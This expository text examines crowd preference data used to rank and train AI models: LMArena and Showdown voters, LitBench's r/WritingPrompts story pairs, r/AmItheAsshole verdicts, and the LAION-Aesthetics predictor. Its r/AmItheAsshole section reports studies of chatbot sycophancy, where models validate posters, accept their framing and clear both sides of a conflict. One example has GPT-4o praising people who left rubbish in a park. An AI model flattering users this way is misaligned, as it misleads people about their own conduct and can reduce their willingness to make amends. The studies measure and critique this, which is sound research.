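*Chatbot Arena* (2024) predicted that the site's users would be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest language models, and said this might bias the results. LMArena now describes its participants as a global community that also includes students, developers and everyday users. Neither description includes figures, and the public voting record gives the language of each prompt but not the voter's age, sex or occupation.

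Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 from 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four votes each. Among votes on chatbots whose versions never changed, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22%. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one person may have several and several people may share one.

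To test how carefully visitors vote, the site's creators also had graduate students at Berkeley fact-check 160 pairs of answers and choose the better answer in each. The students agreed with the visitors' votes 73% to 83% of the time, and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. The creators blame most of the gap on visitors overlooking factual errors. Voters on LMArena, like those on r/askvet, often have to judge an answer by how convincing it sounds.

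The voters' standards have also risen. Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pairs of unchanged chatbots over time and found that the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month. The mix of prompts doesn't seem to explain the increase. Returning voters became harsher, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier ones. But throughout 2024, when voters did pick a winner, they still chose the stronger chatbot about two thirds of the time.

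A preference model trained only on those choices should be largely unaffected. A developer who also used the "both are bad" votes as examples of poor answers would have a problem, because an answer that was acceptable in 2023 might count as poor in 2024.

Voters elsewhere share some of the tastes of LMArena's voters. The data company Scale AI runs a rival ranking called Showdown, whose registered voters compare chatbots during their ordinary conversations. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Voters also liked rich formatting. When Scale AI adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

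Showdown's voters aren't representative of the public either. Their median age is 31, 58% are under 35, and 89% have a college degree. The largest share live in Asia (32%), followed by North America (25%). The preference for long, well-formatted answers may therefore be common to most chatbot users, or only to young graduates who use them.

### Rankings by age, country and profession

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and recorded their age, ethnicity and politics to find out how much the choice of voters matters. Their project, HUMAINE, belongs to Prolific, which also recruited ComPO's human judges. Prolific makes its money by recruiting participants, so it has an interest in showing that self-selected voters are inadequate.

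Each participant chose a topic, sent the same three or more messages to two anonymous chatbots, and then compared them. The researchers fitted an extended Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and gives each chatbot a general score and an adjustment for each demographic group. They then weighted the groups to match census figures. They could thus compare a chatbot's rank among people over 55, for example, with its overall rank.

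| Voters divided by | Average change in a chatbot's rank, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older voters and came first overall. If LMArena's visitors are mostly young, a chatbot like Magistral could easily rank above one that older people would prefer.

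The rank changes probably exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the chatbots had nearly equal scores, especially in the lower half of the table. With scores that close, a slight difference in taste, or chance alone, can move a chatbot several places. But chance affects all three ways of dividing the voters, so it's less likely to explain why age matters most. Petrova and colleagues give no average for country, and the Magistral result is only one example. They didn't study sex or education.

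The HUMAINE panel also had trouble judging some qualities. Participants called a tie 10% of the time when asked which chatbot was better overall, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Most of their conversations were requests for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, which gave the chatbots little opportunity to behave badly. Safety was therefore barely measurable, in Movva and colleagues' terms. LMArena's visitors provide far more evidence about safety because they sometimes ask for things a chatbot will refuse, though they are an unusual sample of voters.

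HUMAINE has grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which also reports that groups of LMArena voters differ substantially over which of two chatbots is better. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economic analysis of LMArena votes, found that tastes vary mainly over style, including tone, formatting and wordiness. Movva and colleagues got a similar result from Community Alignment, where they could follow individual raters. Raters varied most in their preference for lists over prose. The pooled ratings strongly favour lists, but they estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose, and the strength of the preference varied with age, sex and education.

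People in different occupations also ask for different things and favour different models, according to *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which used more than 100,000 comparisons from Showdown. Scale Labs reports that software engineers and non-experts prefer different families of models for coding.

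## Votes on short stories: r/WritingPrompts

A story can succeed only by pleasing its readers, while an answer to a question can be better or worse whether or not readers like it. On the subreddit r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise, others reply with stories based on it, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned these votes into a dataset for training and testing preference models of fiction. At the time, the forum had 18.9 million subscribers and over a million stories.

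Developers also use the votes to choose examples for a model to imitate. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) ranked the forum's stories by score and trained a story-writing model on 25,000 high-scoring ones.

### From votes to story pairs

LitBench's training pairs come from a public collection of the forum's stories, most of them posted between 2014 and 2022. The test pairs come from 2023 onwards, so that the models under test are less likely to have read them already. Fein and colleagues built both sets in the same way:

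1. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words).
2. They dropped pairs in which the winner's lead was less than a quarter of its own score.
3. They applied SHP's timing rule, keeping a pair only if the winner was the later story.
4. They discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. The test stories average 550 words, and many appear in more than one pair.

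A story with 14 upvotes can count as better than one with 10, so a difference of four votes can decide a label on a forum with millions of members. An average amount of herding, where voters follow earlier votes, could account for most of that difference.

Before LitBench balanced the pairs by length, the longer story won 65% of them. Readers may prefer longer stories, but the timing rule may also contribute. It keeps a pair only if the winner was posted later, and longer stories are probably posted later because they take longer to write. Balancing the lengths removes the bias whatever its cause. If voters do prefer longer stories, LitBench deliberately leaves that preference out.

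To check their filters, Fein and colleagues trained small models on larger, less filtered sets. A model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the LitBench test. One trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but without length balancing reached 70%, and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. Both did worse than a model trained on the much smaller filtered set. These results are good evidence for balancing lengths but weaker evidence for the timing rule, because the test pairs also follow that rule.

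### Trained models and chatbots as judges

Fein and colleagues compared general chatbots with preference models trained on these pairs. They gave each chatbot both stories and had it explain its view and then choose one. They wrote six versions of the instructions, three about the quality of the writing and three about which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. They used the most accurate version for each family of chatbots.

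| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 58.1% |

The trained model in the first row is also an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so training on the forum's votes added about 20 points. The better chatbots closed most of that gap without training on the votes. Much of what wins votes on r/WritingPrompts must therefore be either widely recognised as good writing or familiar to chatbots from other text.

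Another kind of trained model, which picks story A or B instead of scoring each one, was almost as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model. But when the researchers trained it to write out reasoning before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72%. They think written reasoning adds noise to judgments of taste. The reasoning may also have been poor, because the model learned it from examples written by GPT-4.1, whose own choices matched the voters' only 70% of the time.

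More recently, in *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose preference models on LitBench. The best was UltraRM-13B, an existing public model, at 69.8%. Their own best model scored 69.6%, up from 67.0% before training. Neither approaches 78%, but only 6,000 of the *EnGRICH* models' 60,000 training pairs came from LitBench, and the rest covered subjects such as mathematics, code and safety. The chatbots in the table are from 2025 or earlier, so the best chatbots may now score well above 73%.

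### Machine-written stories and outside readers

Fein and colleagues then tested whether their model could pick good stories written by chatbots. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the model scored them all. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories. They chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, according to the peer-reviewed version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 version reported a result of 57% to 41%, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

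The researchers take this as confirmation that the model works on new stories. The lead is probably real, since it rests on at least 400 judgments, but it's small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64. Perhaps the 64 stories were similar, or the model can't judge machine-written fiction well because it learned only from stories by people. The crowd workers may also have different tastes from the forum's voters. Nobody showed these stories to members of r/WritingPrompts, so the experiment can't distinguish the last explanation from the others.

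### What the votes favour

To find out what kinds of story win, Fein and colleagues used the method that Movva and colleagues had applied to Reddit and LMArena. These are some of the features that predicted the result:

| Feature of the story | Weight | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist's inner thoughts and feelings | +0.178 | 27% |
| Storytelling that draws attention to itself, such as addressing the reader | +0.157 | 11% |
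| Witty, ironic or darkly funny dialogue | +0.139 | 12% |
| Warm family relationships | +0.107 | 26% |
| A first-person narrator's sustained focus on their own perspective | −0.288 | 27% |
| Long explanations of an invented world | −0.084 | 11% |
| A sudden turn from despair to hope | −0.073 | 5% |
| Vivid pain, illness or death | −0.054 | 4% |

The weights show the direction and relative strength of each preference, but not its effect on win rate. As with the Reddit answers, some of the descriptions are hard to reconcile. A first-person narrator who focuses on their own perspective will usually reveal much inner thought and feeling, yet one of these features has the largest negative weight and the other the largest positive one. The features also leave out most of what the trained model learned. Predictions based on them were right for 61.2% of pairs, 11 points better than guessing, compared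 with 28 points better for the full model.

The researchers also read 50 pairs. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or some wordplay. In one, a tyrant queen won over her opponents with absurd politeness instead of war. Losing stories tended to be dry, confusing or overcrowded with characters, but they didn't usually have bad grammar.

One prompt was for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. In the winning entry, a woman sings behind velvet curtains to thunderous applause, then reaches for the shampoo. In the losing one, Satan finally defeats God and smears the blood on the walls of an asylum. The first has the neater twist, but the prompt required one, so its win is little evidence that the forum likes twists in general. A reader of 50 pairs might suspect that twists help, but testing this would require counting twists in both winning and losing stories.

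LitBench also can't show much about which genres the forum prefers, because the two stories in a pair answer the same prompt and so usually share a genre. A prompt about a dragon, for example, will mostly produce fantasy. The dislike of long explanations is a hint about how readers want fantasy and science fiction told, but not about how much they like either genre.

Fein and colleagues conclude from the features that the votes reflect writing quality and not just popularity. They acknowledge that posting time and an author's reputation can also affect votes, but they measured neither, and their method could not have detected either influence directly because it examined only the stories' text. The timing rule makes early posting especially hard to study because the first story in a thread can enter LitBench only as the losing story in a pair.

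An author's fame could affect the model even though it never sees usernames. If a few popular authors win often, the model may learn to reward their style. Testing it only on authors absent from the training set would show how much of its accuracy depends on having learned particular authors' styles.

### Do professional writers agree?

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, assembled the Writing Quality Benchmark from five sets of comparisons, four judged by experts and one by LMArena's visitors. They also trained a preference model on paragraphs that a chatbot had written and professional writers had edited, with the edited version counting as better. In 2026, Fein and colleagues ran their own best model on the same benchmark, which makes it possible to compare a model trained on Reddit votes with one trained on expert edits:

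| Set | What it compares | Judges | Trained on Reddit votes | Trained on expert edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI writing | Experts | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | AI writing with human or other AI writing | Experts | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| LAMP-test | AI drafts and expert edits | Experts | 47.8% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Human and human writing | Experts | 66.8% | 67.3% |
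| LM Arena | AI and AI writing | Website visitors | 53.8% | 51.0% |

The model trained on Reddit votes did no better than guessing on the first three sets. All three involve AI writing, whereas the forum's voters had compared stories by people, so the result may not reflect a clash between popular and expert taste. Synthetic Mirror hardly tests literary judgment. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, scored 100% on it, so a model can succeed by recognising which passage a person wrote, a skill that training on the forum's votes did not reward.

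Style Mimic, the fairest of the five tests, pairs passages by award-winning authors with imitations by graduate writing students. The model trained on Reddit votes agreed with the experts about as often as the model trained on expert edits did. With about 300 pairs, either result could be off by five points, but both are well above chance. The passages are 200 to 400 words long, so the test covers prose style better than plot or endings, which matter a lot on r/WritingPrompts.

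The expert-trained model has also done well on new AI writing. Nine professional writers ranked different versions of texts by GPT-4o and Llama, and their preferences matched the model's 66% of the time. That is higher than the 56.4% in the LitBench study, but the two studies used different texts and readers. The expert-trained model's training data also included AI paragraphs, unlike the LitBench model's.

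A model trained on expert edits isn't necessarily a good judge of every kind of fiction, though. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the best of four stories. The expert-trained model was right 24.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 66.3% for GPT-4o. The expert-trained model had learned from paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, which may partly explain why it failed with whole stories. The test may also favour chatbots' judgments, because other language models ranked most of the stories before people checked the rankings.

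### Enjoyment or convention

The forum's votes arguably measure what readers enjoy, because nobody pays the voters or tells them which qualities to reward, and they can stop reading whenever they are bored. A professional panel may reward originality or restraint that most readers don't care about. The model's agreement with experts on Style Mimic also suggests that it learned more than the habits of one website.

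Voters on r/WritingPrompts chose a forum for short stories written to a prompt, and a clever punchline may please them more than it would readers of novels. The 2025 version of *LitBench* says that its labels reflect the preferences of Reddit's users, whom it describes as disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Pew's surveys conflict with this on age, since they find that Reddit use is most common among adults under 30. Neither source describes the subreddit's voters specifically.

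The evidence supports using LitBench to judge short fiction of the kind the forum publishes, but not yet treating the model's score as a measure of literary quality, or even of what the general public enjoys. This matters most if a developer uses the score to train a chatbot, because training would make the forum's favourite devices more common in stories for people who didn't ask for them.

Fein and colleagues tested their model against expert judgments, but they didn't ask experts to judge the forum's stories. A better test would show the LitBench test pairs, without scores or usernames, to active members of the forum, ordinary readers who don't use it, and professional writers. If the members' private choices differed from the votes, the likely causes would be herding, fame and exposure. If members and ordinary readers disagreed, the votes would reflect the forum's conventions. Disagreement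 between ordinary readers and professionals would reflect a difference between popular and expert taste.

The professional panel could partly follow WritingPreferenceBench, another test of creative writing. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply a common scoring guide, then scored texts of matched length for creativity, style and emotional resonance. This training makes their scores more consistent but may also make their tastes look more alike than they are, so the professionals judging the forum's stories should choose their favourites before seeing any guide. The researchers would also need to report how often two professionals agree. If they agree on only two thirds of the pairs, a model that matches one of them two thirds of the time is doing as well as another professional would.

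## Verdicts on right and wrong: r/AmItheAsshole

Members of r/AmItheAsshole judge whether a stranger behaved badly, whereas readers of r/WritingPrompts vote on whether they like a story. The forum's creators started it in 2013 after r/AskReddit had repeatedly rejected their question, according to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*. In 2022 Reddit reported that the forum was its most-viewed community, and by August 2026 it had 24.5 million members.

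A poster describes a real conflict and asks who was in the wrong. Members answer in the comments with one of five abbreviations. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, counted how often members used each one in 2,500 posts from 2018 and 2019:

| Verdict | Who is at fault | Share of members' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| NTA ("not the asshole") | The other party | 54.4% |
| YTA ("you're the asshole") | The poster | 29.8% |
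| NAH ("no assholes here") | Nobody | 8.9% |
| ESH ("everyone sucks here") | Everybody | 4.8% |
| INFO | Not enough information | 2.1% |

After 18 hours, a bot tallies the comments and labels the post with a verdict. Over five months from November 2022, it labelled 72% of posts NTA ("not the asshole") and 16% YTA ("you're the asshole").

Researchers pool the verdicts either by counting comments or by taking the verdict of the comment with the most upvotes. If six comments blame the poster and four don't, but the top comment is one of the four, the first method gives 60% against the poster and the second clears them. The second method includes the votes of people who read without commenting, but it also favours early comments. In the same five months, the eventual top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post, which leaves plenty of time for later readers to be swayed by earlier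 votes and comments.

### Who passes judgment

VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides* gives the fullest description of the subreddit's members. It reports the results of a survey that a journalist ran with the moderators' help in August 2019. More than 15,000 people completed it. Of these, 77% were aged 18 to 34, more than 10% were under 18, and 3.4% were 45 or over. About 68% lived in North America and 22% in Europe. About 63% identified as female, although most of Reddit's American users were then men. About three quarters placed themselves left of centre.

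The survey respondents chose to take part and were 1% to 2% of the subscribers. VICE notes that women are often more likely to complete surveys, and a moderator suspected that the forum's angry teenage boys had not responded. The forum is about 20 times larger now, so the figures may no longer describe it.

Just over half of the respondents had never posted or commented, and only 3.6% commented frequently. People who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say they came to pass judgment publicly, although respondents overall cared most about harm and fairness. The people who write verdicts may therefore have somewhat different morals from those who only read them.

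Comments carry usernames, so researchers can study individual judges, which Reddit's anonymous votes don't allow. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) collected 126,716 verdicts from 18,111 commenters whose age and gender were known, an average of seven each, after excluding anyone with more than 100 comments. It sorts verdicts into two categories, counting ESH as blaming the poster and NAH as clearing them. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) does the same. This convenient grouping treats "you were both wrong" the same as "you were wrong".

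### Predicting a divided forum

The full Scruples dataset has 32,766 posts and 626,714 verdicts. In one post, the poster had told a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and closed the door before he could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven members who gave a verdict sided with the poster. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to each post and recovered its original text so that later edits couldn't reveal the verdict.

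They trained language models to predict what share of members would choose each verdict. These aren't preference models in the strict sense, because they don't score competing outputs, but they show what a model can learn when the developer keeps the disagreement. For one post, the loss is

loss = −Σ_j (actual share of verdict j) · log(predicted share of verdict j)

If members split 60 to 40 between two verdicts and the model predicts that split, the loss is 0.67. If it predicts 90 to 10, the loss rises to 0.98, even though it has the right majority. The model therefore has to learn how divided the members are as well as which side is larger.

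A prediction of 50% can still mean either that the members are evenly split or that they mostly agree, with each verdict equally likely to be the one they choose. To separate these cases, Lourie and colleagues had the model output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which are a positive number α for each verdict. The predicted share of a verdict is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum means more confidence in the shares. With two verdicts, values of 50 and 50 represent a confident prediction of an even split, whereas 0.1 and 0.1 represent a guess that nearly everyone will agree on one of them.

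| Predictor | Average loss on test posts |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all five verdicts | 1.61 |
| BERT, a language model | 1.09 |
| RoBERTa, a stronger language model | 1.05 |
| RoBERTa with the Dirichlet output | 1.03 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.74 |

The last row gives the estimated loss for a predictor that knew exactly how members would split on every post. An even split between two verdicts gives a loss of 0.69, so on average the next member's verdict is at least as uncertain as a coin toss. Some of this disagreement is mild, such as between NTA and NAH, which both clear the poster.

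The trained models did poorly. If the overall shares in the first table held for the average post, predicting those shares for every post would give a loss of about 1.13. RoBERTa's loss of 1.03 is only a quarter of the way from that baseline to the best possible score. Training on the members' shares instead of the majority verdict helped slightly, lowering RoBERTa's loss from 1.043 to 1.027 on a separate set of posts.

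The same kind of model did much better on simpler questions. Lourie and colleagues paired short descriptions of actions from the posts and asked five crowd workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The best model scored 0.78 on a measure of accuracy for these pairs, compared with 0.80 for people. Lourie and colleagues conclude that the models had more trouble following complicated stories than learning basic moral judgments. These were language models from 2018 and 2019, and current ones follow stories far better.

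The measured shares are also rough, because half of the posts have eight verdicts or fewer. If the community were evenly divided between two verdicts, eight members would still split 6–2 or more lopsidedly about 29% of the time. The survey in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* used only posts with at least 50 judgments, where a split that lopsided would almost never happen by chance.

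### Delphi and the authority of an average

A year after Scruples, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang et al., 2021) presented Delphi, a model that answers questions about the morality of everyday situations. It learned from 1.7 million judgments in four existing datasets: Social Chemistry, which covers social norms; the everyday-morality part of the ETHICS test; Moral Stories; and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which covers racism, sexism and similar biases. The judgments in all four came from paid crowd workers, not from people who had joined a forum to judge strangers.

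In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues replied that a well-trained model might give roughly the same spread of judgments as a poll of the people who supplied its data, but could not be expected to do more than mimic them. They think the name Delphi, after the Greek oracle, wrongly suggests a general sense of ethics.

The obvious defence, that the data are descriptive, works better for a model that reports a split than for one that gives a verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* calls Delphi's judgments descriptive, and Lourie and colleagues also distinguish describing people's moral views from prescribing what they ought to do. "About 60% of this forum would blame you" is a claim about the forum, and counting votes can prove it wrong. If a model tells a user "that's wrong", the user can't tell whose judgment it is or how many people disagreed, so the same averaged opinion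 reads as a ruling.

Even an accurate description of one community's norms can mislead elsewhere. Lourie and colleagues warn that those norms may be inappropriate for another community and urge developers to consider the norms of their own users.

### The forum as a test of chatbots

More recently, researchers have used the forum to measure sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In one post, a group had found no bins in a park and left their bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top comment blamed them, on the grounds that visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared them and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

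Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave eight language models 4,000 posts, half of which had a top comment blaming the poster. The models cleared the poster in 42% of those, with rates ranging from 18% to 65% across models. The true rates may be higher, because an answer that acknowledged any wrongdoing counted as blaming the poster.

The final version of the study, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested 11 models and looked at how they responded as well as whom they blamed. GPT-4o marked whether each answer validated the poster's feelings or views, whether it was indirect, and whether it accepted the poster's framing of the situation. The score for each quality is

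S = (1/n) Σ (model's answer − human answer)

where an answer counts as 1 if it has the quality and 0 if it doesn't. If a model validates 70 of 100 posters and the top human comments validate 20, the score is 0.50, or 50 percentage points.

To test whether the models were consistent, Cheng and colleagues also took 1,591 posts that the forum had judged NTA and had GPT-4o retell each conflict from the other side. The models could answer only YTA or NTA. A model counted as morally sycophantic if it answered NTA to both versions.

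| Model | Validation, compared with the forum | Accepting the framing, compared with the forum | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +76 points | +34 points | 40% |
| GPT-5 | +45 points | +41 points | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +45 points | +26 points | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 point | −21 points | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +43 points | +40 points | 65% |
| Average of all 11 | +50 points | +34 points | 48% |

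Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated these tests on newer models. They used 1,000 posts whose authors the forum had blamed and 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts. They also compared each company's consumer chatbot with its API, the connection that developers use to send requests to a model directly. These are the combined rates for validation, indirectness, accepting the framing and clearing both sides, without subtracting a human rate:

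| Model | Through the API | In the consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Most earlier studies used the API, so they may have underestimated what ordinary users see. Klem and Peters suspect that companies' instructions to be warm and supportive contribute to the difference between the API and the consumer chatbots, but they can't identify the cause with their study design. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because it cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but 43.0% in the consumer chatbot.

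### Flattery or severity?

A chatbot can be gentler than the forum because it flatters users or because the forum is harsh. These explanations are hard to separate if a test includes only posters whom the forum blamed, because every disagreement about the verdict then counts as leniency. A judge who had no wish to please anyone but disagreed with the forum on a random 20% of posts would appear to flatter 20% of these posters. The same judge would also blame 20% of the posters the forum had cleared, so a fair test has to report disagreements in both directions.

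The verdicts are also open to dispute. *ELEPHANT* describes its posts as cases of clear wrongdoing, but *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which uses 200 posts from the forum, says such posts typically have no single correct judgment. Klem and Peters warn against treating the forum's verdicts as objective moral truth. A test limited to posts on which nearly all members agreed would be more convincing than one that relies on the top comment.

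Validation is an even weaker sign of flattery than a lenient verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet validated posters far more often than the forum's commenters did, yet it cleared both sides in only 15% of pairs. A reply can acknowledge that a poster's anger is understandable and still judge the poster wrong. The forum's most popular comments seldom include that acknowledgment, so much of the gap in validation could come from their bluntness.

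But chatbots are gentler than people in other settings too. *ELEPHANT* includes 3,027 requests for advice from earlier studies, each with a human answer. Models validated the person asking in 72% of cases, and people did so in 22%. This 50-point gap is the same size as the one on r/AmItheAsshole. The forum's severity can't explain the result for these requests, although the people who answered them may also have tended to be blunt.

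Asking about both sides of a conflict gives better evidence, because a model with harsh or lenient standards should still apply them consistently. But clearing both narrators isn't always flattery. A model that finds neither person at fault has to answer NTA twice, because NAH isn't an option. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) both let models choose among all five verdicts, and using that format for the paired accounts would solve this.

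A model that answered every post by tossing a coin would clear both sides 25% of the time, more often than GPT-5 did. However, the models weren't answering at random. Klem and Peters put each pair to the consumer chatbots three times and got the same result all three times in 91.4% of cases.

The retold stories are a bigger problem. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a 2026 course project by Alexis Wang, found that 52% of them had lost important details. Using only faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. In one pair, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. In the retelling, the mother asks about "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. A reader who heard only one of these accounts could sincerely side with the person telling it.

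People may also clear both sides of such a conflict. Cheng and colleagues say that people would endorse only one side, but there is no human rate to compare with their score for clearing both. Peter Ditto, a psychologist, told VICE that posters seem to convince many of the forum's members, and that readers given the same information as the person who acted tend to think as that person does. The forum clears most posters, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test whether people clear both sides by showing each side's account to a different group of members and counting how often both groups clear the narrator.

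Rewriting the posts in the third person helps to distinguish pleasing the user from believing the story. If a chatbot is soft because the user is being judged, it should become stricter when the story is about somebody else. GPT-4o's excess validation on the blamed posts fell from 76 points to 32 after this change, although part of the drop may come from having nobody present to comfort. The rate at which it cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and the rate for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 67% to 68%. Much of the softness therefore seems to depend on speaking to the person concerned, while the inconsistent verdicts may come more from accepting whichever account the model reads.

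ChatGPT accepted the poster's framing 29.9 points more often in the consumer version than through the API. The API and the consumer chatbots received the same r/AmItheAsshole posts, so the forum's severity didn't cause the increase.

A developer could use the forum's answers to make a chatbot validate users less, and Cheng and colleagues tried something close to this. They trained a small Llama model with DPO on pairs of answers written by language models. They preferred the validating answer when people on the forum or in the other advice data had validated the poster, and the other answer when they hadn't. On posts where the forum blamed the poster, the model's excess validation fell from 58 points to −3, so it validated posters about as often as the forum's top comments do. Similar training didn't get the model to question the poster's framing, and its excess acceptance of that framing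 grew from 35 points to 41.

Matching the forum is an improvement only if its bluntness is good for the people asking. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how sycophantic answers affect users. One experiment used four posts in which the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. GPT-4o rewrote its answers to blame the poster, using the human commenters' arguments but keeping its own style, so that participants saw different verdicts in the same polite tone. In another experiment, people discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot, and those given a sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. That is harmful if they were at fault, but someone the forum had blamed unfairly would have less to apologise for.

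## Scores for beautiful images: the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

Preference models can score pictures as well as text. One of the best known, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, predicts how people shown a picture would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, built it for LAION, the non-profit he founded in 2021 to make open datasets and AI models.

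LAION had collected links to billions of captioned images on the web, far more than people could rate. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) reports using the predictor to score the 2.37 billion with English captions. About 600 million, a quarter of them, scored 5 or higher. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained its first version on these. Only 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher, and researchers often use this smaller set to improve image generators. They also use the predictor to grade generated pictures and as a reward in training, as in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026).

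### From a picture to a rating

The predictor relies on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings. The predictor multiplies each number in the picture's embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the numbers in the embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

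The training data are ratings of single pictures, so the scores are meant to share one scale, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. A developer can therefore apply one cut-off to billions of unrelated pictures. The drawback of the simple formula is that a trait adds the same amount to every picture's score, to the extent that CLIP represents the trait the same way each time. If blurred backgrounds helped portraits win photography contests, a blurred background would also raise the score of a street scene, whether or not it suited the scene.

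### Who supplied the ratings

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced how Schuhmann built the predictor, using its code, its datasets and a video in which he explains his decisions. It learned from 428,632 images in three datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Share of the total | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 60% | 210 | Users of a photography contest site |
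| SAC | 146,372 | 34% | 1.2 | 294 AI-art enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) contains photographs that people entered in contests on dpchallenge.com, an English-language website, between 2002 and 2012. For SAC (Simulacra Aesthetic Captions), members of AI-art chat groups generated pictures with a bot and rated them. Schuhmann added LAION-Logos to make the predictor better at judging images with text in them.

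The contest site supplied more than 50 million ratings, and the other two datasets together supplied fewer than 250,000. But training used each image's average rating, so one enthusiast's rating of a generated picture counted about as much as 200 photographers' votes on a photograph. The 50 most active enthusiasts gave 87.4% of the SAC ratings, so roughly 30% of the scores in the training data came mainly from them. Voting on Reddit is about as unequal, but far more people vote there.

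Nobody surveyed these raters. Taylor and colleagues infer that most of the contest voters were Western, since the site is in English and less than a third of the world's population was online at the time. SAC's documentation assumes that its users lived largely in the United States and Europe, and warns that their taste will lean towards fantasy and the esoteric.

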